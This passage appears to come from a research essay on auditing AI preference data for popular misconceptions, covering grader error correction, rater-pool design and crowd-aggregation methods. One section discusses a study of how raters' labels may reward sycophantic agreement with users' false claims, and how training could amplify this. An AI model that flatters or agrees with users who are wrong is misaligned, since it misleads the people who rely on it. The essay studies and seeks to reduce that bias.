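An auditor can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so a language model will have to do much of the marking. Its sensitivity is the share of affirming answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it doesn't flag. The auditor can estimate both by marking a sample by hand.

Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 12% of chosen answers as affirming a myth. The true rate is

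(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%

Of 10,000 answers, 875 affirm the myth, and the checker flags 744 of them. It also wrongly flags 456 of the other 9,125, so 38% of its flags are false alarms.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 93%, the same 12% would correspond to a true rate of 6.4%, and if it were 97%, to 11.0%. Measuring a specificity near 95% to within 2 points takes about 460 hand-marked answers that don't affirm the myth, and many auditors will be tempted to mark fewer.

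These mistakes do more damage to the pairs. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are real misconception pairs and 9,000 have two answers that both correct the myth. If the checker marks each answer independently, it keeps 815 of the real pairs and adds 855 false ones. Raters' choices in the false pairs don't depend on the myth, so the answer wrongly marked as affirming it wins about half of them. If raters chose the myth in 20% of the real pairs, the audit would report that they chose it in 36%.

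If people read every pair the checker keeps, they can remove all the ones it kept by mistake. Here that means reading 1,670 pairs instead of 10,000. The audit would still lose the 185 real pairs that the checker missed, but this matters only if they differ from the other real pairs, for example by affirming the myth more subtly.

### Comparing the result with the formula

Suppose an audit covers false claims that a quarter of raters believe and another quarter have no opinion on. If raters check one claim in five, the formula predicts that the false answer will win 31% of the time. In the audit, it wins 38% of 400 pairs, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

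Raters who never checked anything would produce 38%. But so would raters who checked as often as assumed, if the false answers were slightly better presented (an advantage of about 0.3 in log-odds). An auditor can separate these explanations by fitting a logistic regression to the pairs:

log-odds that the false answer wins = α + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in formatting)

α is the log-odds when both answers have the same length and formatting. If α still corresponds to 38%, length and formatting aren't the cause, and the raters probably checked answers less often or believed the misconception more often than the surveys suggested.

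An auditor can get a cleaner answer by creating new pairs that differ only in the claim. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this approach to study features such as length and jargon. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been through the model. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. To test a myth, an auditor could have a model turn a correcting answer into an affirming one and back, then show the two rewritten versions to raters from the original pool.

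What raters mean by truth might also cause a mismatch with the formula. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that when Kirk and colleagues asked the 1,500 PRISM participants how a chatbot should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested. Some of them wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. A rater who wanted unpopular views might choose a vaccine myth, believing it is the more honest answer.

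*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for bias caused by raters' state when they judge, rather than by their beliefs. A rater who believes a myth should favour it at any hour, so timestamps and repeated questions would help to distinguish the two kinds of bias.

### The Meta study of three datasets

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published the audit closest to this procedure. They drew up to 50,000 examples each from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 18,060 examples from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment, or 41,783 in total.

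Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, then labelled each claim using the validity scheme described earlier. It placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and flagged those that showed inappropriate agreement. Raters in Community Alignment picked one of four answers, so each choice produced three pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs | Only the chosen answer flagged | Only the rejected answer flagged | Gap in points | Flagged answer won, when only one was flagged |
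|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,064 | 8.8% | 6.4% | +2.3 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 10.9% | 8.8% | +2.0 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 6.6% | 6.5% | +0.1 | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data reward flattery only weakly and inconsistently. The gaps are small mainly because both answers had the same flag in 80% to 87% of pairs. The last column, calculated from their figures, excludes those pairs. When the flags differed, the answer that inappropriately agreed with the user won slightly more than half the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

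Training can magnify a small lead like this. A 58% win rate is an advantage of about 0.32 in log-odds. If a reward model learned exactly that advantage, the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analysed would raise the agreeing answer's share from 50% to 83% at a strength of β = 5. This is only an illustration, since the Meta researchers didn't train any models on these labels.

Raters also disliked the opposite mistake, wrongly challenging a valid claim. When only one of the two answers did this, it won 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 39% in Community Alignment and 41% in HH-RLHF. That preference is reasonable, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward, and the model could then agree with users who are wrong.

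### Invalid factual claims and American raters

Most of these results mix facts with moral judgments, self-image and praise for users' work, which hides large differences. On invalid claims about morals or other people, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points.

The closest figure for popular misconceptions comes from comparisons involving invalid factual claims, judged by Community Alignment's American raters. They chose the more agreeable answer in 29.3% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.2%, a gap of 10.1 points. The rest were ties.

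This gap comes from a small sample of 375 comparisons, which were drawn from only about 125 choices among four answers. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a range of roughly +3 to +17 points. If the three comparisons from each choice contain no more information than one comparison, the range is −2 to +22, which includes zero. The gap is also one of 16 that the researchers calculated for American raters, and with 16 small samples, a few gaps will look large by chance.

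When American raters preferred one answer, they chose the more agreeable one about equally often on valid claims (59%) and invalid claims (60%). The gap on valid factual claims was only +3.4 points largely because 80% of those comparisons were ties, compared with 52% of the invalid ones. The smaller gap is therefore not good evidence that Americans reward agreement most when the user is wrong.

An answer can be more agreeable and still be true. If one answer corrects the user firmly and another gently, the gentle one scores as more agreeable, but a rater who chooses it hasn't rewarded a misconception.

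### How far to trust the grader

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader against three of the researchers on 299 answers. It matched the majority on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader had flagged an answer that most of the researchers had not, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 86%. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

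They also had two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade many of the same pairs. On the 28,402 answers that all three graded, the default grader flagged 42.1%, Claude 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6%. Correcting the default grader's figure for a specificity of 86% gives

(0.421 + 0.857 − 1) / (1.000 + 0.857 − 1) = 32%

This is close to the other two models. It suggests that the default grader flags too much, and that about a third of the answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena did agree inappropriately by the researchers' definition.

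The graders' totals were similar, but they often disagreed about individual answers. Each pair agreed on 71% to 78% of flags, with kappa scores between 0.39 and 0.52, which is only moderate. They agreed even less often (54% to 61%) about which of two answers was more agreeable. Still, all three found that chosen answers were more agreeable on average in every dataset. Random grading errors tend to shrink a gap, so raters' real preference for agreeable answers may be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

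### Errors that no user stated

The Meta study measures whether an answer agrees with a claim the user made, so it misses false beliefs that the answer introduces. If a user asks "what should I take for a cold?" and the rater picks the answer that recommends antibiotics, the study doesn't count the error. It also doesn't count a myth that an answer adds after the user says something true. These cases could be common, since people often ask questions without stating a belief.

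The study also counts much that isn't a popular misconception, such as praise for a bad plan or agreement with an error that only one person makes. It can count an answer that leaves out a needed correction as inappropriate agreement, while the procedure above would mark that answer as silent. The 55% and 58% therefore can't confirm or refute the formula's predictions.

The study's code is public, so an auditor could rerun the grader, take the claims it labels invalid and factual, and match them against a list of misconceptions whose prevalence is known. The auditor would then need a second search to find the neutral questions that the study left out.

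### The check of 50 HH-RLHF answers

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, had three people check whether the chosen answers in 50 examples from HH-RLHF were correct. More than 40% were wrong, though with so few examples the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

Góral and colleagues used GPT-4o to restrict their sample to questions about mathematics. They draw a lesson about knowledge-based tasks in general, but their result can't be extended to HH-RLHF's answers on health or economics. These errors are also not misconceptions in the sense used here, because few people hold a false belief about the square root of 9.

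The check doesn't show that raters preferred wrong answers, because the rejected answer may have been wrong too. Góral and colleagues print three flawed examples:

- For the square root of 9, the rater chose "3.16" over "3". This is a real case of a rater rewarding an error.
- For the value of z in 23z + 3 = 10, the rater chose 0.7 over 2.6. The right answer is about 0.30, so both were wrong and the rater picked the closer one.
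- For 27 + 10, neither answer gave a number.

We can learn little about raters from the 40% figure, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each answer in a pair is wrong with the same probability, independently of the other.

| How raters choose | Share of all answers that are wrong | Chosen answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always pick a right answer if there is one | 65% | 42% | 88% |
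| They pick at random | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The same 42% could come from perfect raters judging a very weak model or from careless raters judging a better one. The models behind HH-RLHF date from 2022 or earlier, when models often got arithmetic wrong. Checking the 50 rejected answers as well would have shown which explanation was closer to the truth.

A small experiment by the same team shows why people label such pairs anyway. Fifty people took a 30-question arithmetic quiz in which three questions offered two wrong options, though they could type a different answer. They averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the normal questions, so they could do the sums. But they spotted an average of only two of the three trick questions, and 14 people spotted none. A rater who chooses a wrong answer may simply have assumed they had to pick one of the two.

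Góral and colleagues note that Meta let raters labelling data for its Llama 3.1 models write their own answer when neither option was good enough. An auditor can learn more from such data because these answers show what the raters thought was true.

### Using another model as the auditor

In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues audited five public preference datasets with a reward model that had not been used to make them. They scored both answers in each pair. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen answer scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. It scored higher more often in the fifth, which contains only code.

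The method is cheap and can find pairs that deserve a second look, but it doesn't test accuracy. A reward model that learned a myth from its own raters will agree with the label on a pair that rewards the myth, so the worst misconception pairs could go unflagged. Some mismatches may also come from the reward model's own biases. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models tended to favor longer, vaguer and more jargon-filled answers, while human raters on the whole slightly disfavored them.

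Asking models directly about accuracy works better, but it isn't reliable enough to use alone. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, used GPT-4o to sort answers into accurate and inaccurate, then Claude Sonnet 3.7 to pick the most accurate answer in each set of four. It discarded about 30% of the sets because the two models disagreed.

Some errors survived even this filter. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examines 20 suspicious-looking labels from that test and finds that about half of them identified the wrong answer as more accurate. The error rate in the whole test must be lower, because the researchers picked suspicious items.

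Popular misconceptions are a particular risk for this method because two models trained on much the same text may agree on the same myth. For claims on the list, the checker should compare each answer with the recorded evidence, not with what it learned in training.

### Named misconceptions and TruthfulQA

There seems to be no published audit that counts how often raters in an existing dataset chose the false answer on named misconceptions. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* comes closest with its experiment on 266 misconceptions, but it used new prompts and answers written for the experiment. It shows how raters choose when given a pair of answers about a misconception. An audit would also show how many such pairs a real dataset contains and which answers the raters preferred.

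About half of those 266 misconceptions came from TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health claims. TruthfulQA is a public test from 2021 with 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular false beliefs. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a source, so the test already provides much of what the first step of an audit needs. An auditor could use it in three ways.

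The easiest method is to have a program search a preference dataset for prompts that resemble each question. A checker can then use the reference answers to help mark the replies. Djuhera and colleagues classified between 37% and 51% of the prompts in the four general datasets as requests for information, so there is plenty of material to search. Still, each question will probably match only a handful of prompts.

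Another way to audit the dataset is to test a reward model already trained on it. The auditor gives the model the true and false answers to each question, rewritten to the same length and style, and counts how often the false one scores higher. This measures what the model learned, which depends on the training method as well as the data.

The most informative audit would collect new labels from the same rater pool. If a different rater judged the true and false answers to each of the 817 questions, the audit could measure a rate near 31% to within about 3 points. Before the judging starts, a separate group from the same pool should say whether each claim is true, false or unknown to them. Their answers would give the belief share and undecided share without a national survey, and would allow the first direct test of the formula.

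TruthfulQA lists misconceptions but doesn't record how many people believe each one. Developers have used it for years, so recent models may have been trained on its questions and answers, which could make a reward model look more accurate than it is. Some of its questions are about superstitions or sayings that few chatbot users ask about, so an auditor should add the health, economic and political claims from recent surveys.

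False answers written for an audit may also make the test too easy. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models had more trouble with errors a chatbot made on its own than with errors a chatbot was told to make. If raters are like reward models in this respect, they will spot false answers written for an audit more often than those that arise naturally in their work.

Djuhera and colleagues trained two open models on each of the five datasets and measured their TruthfulQA scores before and after. Every dataset raised both models' scores, by between 0.5 and 10 points. HelpSteer, which relies on human ratings, produced some of the smaller gains, about 0.6 points for each model.

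This is mildly reassuring, since training on these datasets didn't make the models more likely to endorse myths overall. But the code-only dataset raised one model's score by 9 points, though it can hardly have taught the model anything about popular beliefs. The score must depend partly on something else, such as how a model handles the test format. An average over 817 questions could also rise while a model became more likely to endorse a few very popular myths, and finding those requires a count for each claim.

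## Changing the pool: mixing countries and adding specialists

If an audit shows that raters have rewarded a myth, the developer may want to hire raters from another country, who might not share the belief, or specialists, who might know better. But new raters bring false beliefs of their own, so the developer has to check whether the change removes the error or replaces it with another.

### When more raters help

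In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists his two assumptions about the voters as competence and independence. Competence means that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and independence means, roughly, that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both hold, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows (McCoy and Prelec, 2017, *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*).

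Conversely, if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, bigger groups are wrong more often, and a single voter does best.

Suppose a developer asks five raters to judge each misconception pair and keeps the majority's choice. If each rater picks the false answer with probability q, the majority picks it with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The three terms cover the cases where three, four and five raters pick the false answer. To isolate the effect of the pool, we assume that nobody checks or is undecided, so q is the belief share. The table shows three imaginary beliefs in pools drawn from two countries. In each cell, the first figure is the belief share and the second is how often a majority of five raters picks the false answer.

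| Pool | Belief common in A | Belief common in B | Belief common everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from country A | 70%, 84% | 20%, 6% | 60%, 68% |
| All from country B | 20%, 6% | 75%, 90% | 60%, 68% |
| Half from each | 45%, 41% | 47.5%, 45% | 60%, 68% |
| 30% from A, 70% from B | 35%, 24% | 58.5%, 66% | 60%, 68% |

Mixing the two countries equally lowers the share of raters who hold the false belief common in A from 70% to 45%, but a pool drawn only from B would do far better. If five raters judge each pair and the majority decides, the false answer still wins 41% of the time. With 101 raters per pair that would fall to about 16%, but few developers would pay for so many.

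Mixing raters from different countries doesn't help when 60% of people in every country hold the same false belief. Majority voting makes the problem worse, raising how often the false answer wins from 60% with one rater to 68% with five and 98% with 101.

In the last row, country B supplies 70% of the labels, which cuts support for A's belief to 35% but gives B's belief a majority. Both beliefs stay below 50% only if A supplies between about 46% and 60% of the labels. A third country would add new beliefs to balance.

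National surveys show a similar trade-off. Replacing German raters with Indian ones would cut the share who believe electric cars are as bad as petrol cars from 50% to 38%, but would roughly double the share who believe the risks of childhood vaccination outweigh the benefits. In an even mix, just over 40% would hold each belief.

Some false beliefs are too common everywhere for mixing countries to work. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, an average of 51% of people who had seen neither the false claim nor a correction agreed that the Gates Foundation was going to make enormous profits from COVID-19 vaccines. A pool drawn equally from those countries would split almost evenly on that claim. The claim that mRNA vaccines permanently alter DNA had 36% support, so a majority of five raters would choose it only about 25% of the time.

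The same experiment tested claims specific to each country, which 31% of people there believed on average. Foreign raters help against a local belief only if they know it's false, and they may never have heard of it. If the foreign raters all guess, an even mix of local and foreign raters picks the false answer about 40% of the time, which is worse than using local raters alone.

### What majority voting does to the reward

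A reward model learns from the log-odds of each choice. When 45% of raters hold the false belief, the correction leads by 0.20 in log-odds, and using the majority vote of five raters raises the lead to 0.38. When 60% hold it, the false answer leads by 0.41, and majority voting raises that to 0.77. Majority voting multiplies the lead by about 1.9 in both cases, but it requires five times as many judgments.

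Formatting could also reverse the true answer's lead of 0.20. The formatting advantage described earlier was 0.64, so if only the false answer used lists, raters from the even mix would pick it 61% of the time. Mixing countries often turns a firm preference for a myth into a near tie, and presentation can then decide which answer raters prefer.

Which raters see which pairs also matters. If a vendor sends half the pairs to five raters in A and the other half to five raters in B, the majority picks the false answer 84% of the time in the first half and 6% in the second. The average is still 45%, so the extra votes don't lower the overall rate. Developers should therefore have raters from both A and B judge each pair.

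### Why raters' errors bunch together

Condorcet's independence assumption is harder to meet than it looks. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that it requires the truth to be the latest common cause of everyone's votes. But members of many expert panels judge from the same evidence, and adding members can't correct evidence that misleads all of them. Raters who learned about colds from the same doctors are in a similar position.

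In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a basic tension between independence and competence. Misconceptions illustrate it. For a single claim, raters drawn at random err independently, because knowing that one rater believes it doesn't help predict whether the next one does. But most of them may be wrong about that claim. Across all claims, most raters are probably right most of the time, but they make mistakes on the same few claims, so the errors aren't independent.

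Suppose 10% of raters are wrong about each of 70 claims and 60% are wrong about each of 30 others. The average error rate is 25%. Majorities of five raters would be wrong 21% of the time, compared with 10% if raters were equally likely to be wrong about every claim. Nearly all of those wrong majorities would be on the 30 claims that most raters get wrong. A developer therefore can't predict how well majority voting will work just from a vendor's statement that its raters are 75% accurate.

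### Lay crowds and fact-checkers

Majority methods have done best in experiments on news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 American MTurk workers each rated 20 articles from a set of 207, most of which Facebook's systems had flagged as possibly misleading or widely shared. The workers saw only the headline and opening lines, while three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

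The three fact-checkers agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They all gave the same verdict on 49% of articles. The researchers then built politically balanced groups of lay raters and compared their average ratings with the fact-checkers' average.

| Lay raters per article | Publisher shown? | Correlation with fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
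| 8 | Yes | 0.58 |
| 12 | No | 0.57 |
| 22 | Yes | 0.66 |

Neither of the smaller groups differed significantly from the 0.62 benchmark, and the group of 22 beat it. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because averaging three fact-checkers removes some of their individual errors, while the benchmark compares individual fact-checkers with each other. Still, the result is impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article. With ten raters, the labour cost about $0.90 per article.

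Individual raters often misjudged headlines, so the crowd's accuracy came from averaging their ratings. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced one.

In the other test, Arechar, Allen and colleagues had 8,527 people in 16 countries, including India, the Philippines, Nigeria and South Africa, rate true and false headlines about COVID-19 (*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*). In every country, the average score from ten raters placed a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one more than 80% of the time. With fifteen raters, the rate was above 90% in almost every country.

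The study shows that lay crowds can work outside the US, but each crowd came from a single country, so the study didn't test whether mixing countries improves them.

### How headlines differ from old myths

Most people have no settled view on a headline they've just seen, so their mistakes differ and mostly average out, unlike mistakes that come from a shared misconception. Allen and colleagues also note that most of their headlines were implausible, which is seldom true of a myth that two-thirds of the public believes.

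The success rates are averages over many headlines, so they may not reveal a few that nearly everyone gets wrong. Even on articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, a crowd of 26 misclassified about 17%. Popular myths could make up much of that 17%, though the researchers didn't sort the errors this way.

Ranking true headlines above false ones is also easier than rejecting the false ones. A crowd that gave every true headline five points out of six for accuracy and every false one four would rank them perfectly while thinking all the false ones fairly accurate. People in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as people in the UK did, yet Indian crowds ranked most headlines correctly.

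Some of the COVID-19 headlines came from the World Health Organization's list of myths, so the second study is closer to this question than the first. But the crowd compared headlines on different subjects, while a rater judging a misconception pair has to take a side on one claim. Arechar and colleagues warn that prompting people to think about accuracy is unlikely to help with false claims that are widely believed.

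### The "surprisingly popular" answer

A majority vote treats everyone's opinion as equally informative, but some claims would spread whether or not they were true. McCoy and Prelec give an example that fits myths well. Suppose 80% of people would have heard supporting evidence for a claim if it were true, and 70% would have heard it if it were false. Someone who starts undecided and hears the evidence should now think the claim slightly more likely than not (53%). If the claim is false, 70% of people will still believe it, despite having reasoned sensibly.

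To learn anything from that vote, you need to know what vote to expect. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, McCoy and Sebastian Seung proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer, then picking the answer that got more votes than people predicted.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate it with geography. Most people think that Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles, but it is 86 miles west. Suppose 30% know this and expect only 15% of others to know it. The other 70% expect 90% to agree with them, leaving 10% for the right answer. The average prediction for "west" is

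0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 10% = 11.5%

The actual vote for "west" is 30%, far above the prediction, so the method picks it even though it lost the vote.

In the first tests, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions ranging from state capitals to dermatologists' diagnoses, according to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. If a majority got 30 out of 100 questions wrong, that reduction would leave about 24 errors.

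For a misconception, let b be the share who believe it, x the share of believers that believers expect, and y the share that everyone else expects. The method picks the correction only when

bx + (1 − b)y > b

The following table applies this to four cases. The Reno figures are those above, and the rest are illustrative.

| Case | Believe it | Believers expect | Others expect | Average expectation | Method picks |
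|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reno is east of Los Angeles | 70% | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | Truth |
| Popular myth, but people who know better think others do too | 60% | 61% | 30% | 49% | Myth |
| Conspiracy theory whose believers know they are a minority | 25% | 35% | 15% | 20% | Myth |
| Everyone in the pool believes it | 100% | 95% | – | 95% | Myth |

The second case uses expectations from a real study that McCoy and Prelec describe. Researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who agreed expected 61% of others to agree, while those who refused expected 30% to agree. People often overestimate how many others think as they do, and if those who know the truth overestimate by enough, the method fails.

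The conspiracy theory is more troubling, because an ordinary vote would have got it right. Prelec told MIT News that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". That is good advice when those people have specialist knowledge, but it also gives extra weight to people who are proud of rejecting the official account. A developer should test the method on claims already known to be true or false before letting it overrule a majority.

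The last case shows the most basic limit. If nobody in the pool knows the answer, there is no informed minority to find. The economist Aurelien Baillon also points out that people with no idea what others think may guess 50%, and then the method returns the majority's answer.

Later results were mixed. Rutchick and colleagues compared the method with majority voting on predictions of sports results and the 2018 US midterm elections. "Tested" people are those who scored highly on a knowledge quiz.

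| What people predicted | Group | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| American football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| American football games | Tested | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections | All MTurk workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections | Tested | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball games | Fans and sport psychology students | 65.9% | 67.3% |

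The method's lead among tested football fans is two or three games out of 216, so chance could explain it. Match results also differ from settled facts because nobody knows them in advance. Still, the table suggests that the method needs knowledgeable people in the group, and that asking people whether they're experts is a poor way to find them.

To use surprisingly popular voting for preference data, a developer would also have to ask raters how many others would choose each answer in a pair. Full rankings are harder. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that a direct extension would ask each voter to predict how common every possible ordering is. InstructGPT contractors ranked up to nine answers at once, and nine answers have 362,880 possible orderings, so a developer would need a simpler question.

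The predictions can also help identify good raters. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, used people's predictions of others' forecasts to give likely experts more weight without knowing their past record. Their method beat the alternatives on 500 yes-or-no questions.

### Using predictions as labels

Another approach asks raters the same extra question but uses their prediction as the label. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) tested this in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* with 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants rated from 0 to 1 how strongly they agreed that statements about topics such as abortion and gun control counted as arguments. They then estimated how a group split equally between the two parties had answered.

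In the first experiment, the two parties' median judgments of Democratic arguments were 0.15 apart, but their predictions were 0.02 apart. For Republican arguments, the gap was 0.14 for judgments and 0.01 for predictions. Paying people for accurate predictions made no noticeable difference. With fewer than 19 raters per item, the average prediction was closer to the whole group's average judgment than the raters' own judgments were. When all the raters came from one party, predictions were closer up to about 40 raters.

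This is useful for measuring public opinion, and a developer with a lopsided pool could use it for questions of tone. It is unsuitable for factual questions. If 60% of people believe a myth, a rater who predicts their preferences perfectly will label the false answer as preferred, even knowing it is false. Participants in this experiment also made prediction errors. They overestimated how much Republicans would reject Democratic arguments, which pulled the predictions toward the middle of the scale.

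On factual claims, developers should therefore collect each rater's own choice as well as their prediction of what others will choose. Comparing the two can reveal an informed minority, while predictions alone only give a second estimate of how popular the myth is.

### Education and specialist knowledge

A college degree predicts less about how well people tell true headlines from false ones than attention or analytic thinking does. Arechar and colleagues measured how well personal traits predicted the gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines. For a difference of one standard deviation in each trait, the gap was wider by 1.6 percentage points for having a college degree, 3.4 for scoring well on a test of analytic thinking, 4.0 for passing attention checks and 4.9 for caring about accuracy when sharing news. These are correlations, but a developer who can screen raters on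 only one trait should probably choose attention, because applicants can easily claim to care about accuracy.

Education made a much bigger difference in the Bangalore study, where graduates were half as likely as less educated participants to prefer the customary medical advice. How much education helps seems to depend on whether schooling covers the particular claim.

Knowledge of the subject can help more. In the football study, majority votes were right 59.0% of the time among the top quiz scorers, compared with 53.9% among all students. In the election study, the same kind of selection raised the figure by only half a percentage point. Allen and colleagues found that choosing people with above-average political knowledge roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers, but didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26. Knowledgeable raters save money when developers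 collect only a few votes per pair.

None of these people were specialists judging chatbot answers, so the figures are a rough guide to what a doctor or an economist would add. Specialists can also share an error within their own field. MIT News reports that art professionals tended to underestimate prices, and that combining their votes made the bias worse. The Indian doctors who prescribe antibiotics for viral infections are a closer example. Specialists from one place may agree only because they had the same training.

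Outside their field, specialists are best treated as educated lay people. A cardiologist's opinion about tariffs deserves no extra weight. Even a related degree may not help, since shoppers with economics degrees were more likely than those without economics training to say that tariffs protect jobs. A vendor's promise that "80% of our raters have advanced degrees" means little unless the work goes to people with relevant degrees.

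Specialists help least when a developer spreads them across a general pool of raters. Suppose 67% of lay raters and 5% of doctors believe that antibiotics cure colds. If doctors supply a tenth of the labels, the share of labels from raters who hold the belief falls only to 61%, and doctors would have to supply more than a quarter to bring it below half. If the developer instead sends every question about colds to doctors, the share falls to 5%.

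Sending them only those questions also costs less. At Outlier's top rate for US doctors, a three-minute judgment costs $9, so having doctors judge every pair in a 100,000-pair dataset would cost $900,000. If 2% of the pairs concern medical claims, having them judge only those would cost $18,000.

An even cheaper option is to pay specialists to write the right answer to each common question, with a source, and have ordinary raters apply it. An hour of a doctor's time on antibiotics and colds would cost $180, however many pairs the answer covers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. People labelled a small set of preference pairs under strict rules, which required a search engine for fact-checking tasks. The models then used those labels as examples when judging many more pairs. The final dataset has 26 million pairs, and reward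 models trained on it beat earlier open ones on seven benchmarks.

The benchmarks didn't measure popular misconceptions. The procedure also kept pairs without further review when its best reward model was confident in them, so a myth that the model had already learned could have stayed in the data. But the method depends more on what raters do than on who they are, so it is less sensitive to the beliefs of any one country.

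### More votes or more time

The same budget can pay for more raters or more time per rater. At $14.50 an hour, five people spending three minutes each cost about $3.63, the same as one person spending 15 minutes. If, as assumed earlier, reading takes two minutes and each check takes one, the single rater could check 13 of 20 claims, or 65%. The table compares the two options, assuming the five raters check nothing and the single rater errs in 5% of checks.

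| Share of the pool that believes the myth | Majority of five, no checking | One rater with 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 10% |
| 45% | 41% | 19% |
| 60% | 68% | 24% |

Collecting more votes works better for myths that few people believe, but giving a single rater more time works better once a little over a quarter of the pool believes a myth. The single rater's figures assume that the rater uses the extra time, which a developer can encourage with test pairs and hourly pay.

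### A rule for choosing

You can choose a remedy for a particular claim by comparing the groups you could hire from. For each group, add the share who believe the claim to half the share who are undecided, and check whether the total exceeds one half.

1. **Below a quarter everywhere.** Keep the pool and collect several votes per pair. In the US, the claim that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles falls into this group.
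2. **Above half nearly everywhere.** Changing countries won't help, and majority votes will do harm. Give raters a sourced answer or time to look one up, or send the question to specialists who have shown that they know it. The belief that antibiotics cure colds and flu belongs here.
3. **Above half in some countries and well below in others.** Send the claim to raters in a country where most people know it is false, rather than diluting it in a mixed pool. Raw milk is an example, with South African and Indian raters at one end and American raters at the other. Don't use raters who have simply never heard of the claim.
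4. **Common in one party.** Balance the parties within the same country, and then take a majority. About 42% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans believe that the Butler shooting was staged. If nobody is undecided, a majority of five Democrats would pick the false answer 35% of the time, and a majority of five from an even mix would pick it 10% of the time.

Claims between these groups, such as one that 40% of people believe in every country, need more checking rather than different raters.

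The party rule suits the US because its two main parties are similar in size. Allen and colleagues warn that where one group greatly outnumbers another, averaging ratings lets the majority get false claims about the minority accepted as true. A pool of raters that mirrors the population could consistently reward false claims about an ethnic minority, so the developer should rely on a source for such claims.

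A developer who knows enough about a claim to choose its raters can usually put the correct answer in the instructions. A mixed pool is more useful for claims nobody has thought to list. The developer can't tell which of those are myths, but drawing raters from several countries makes it less likely that one country's errors will dominate the labels.
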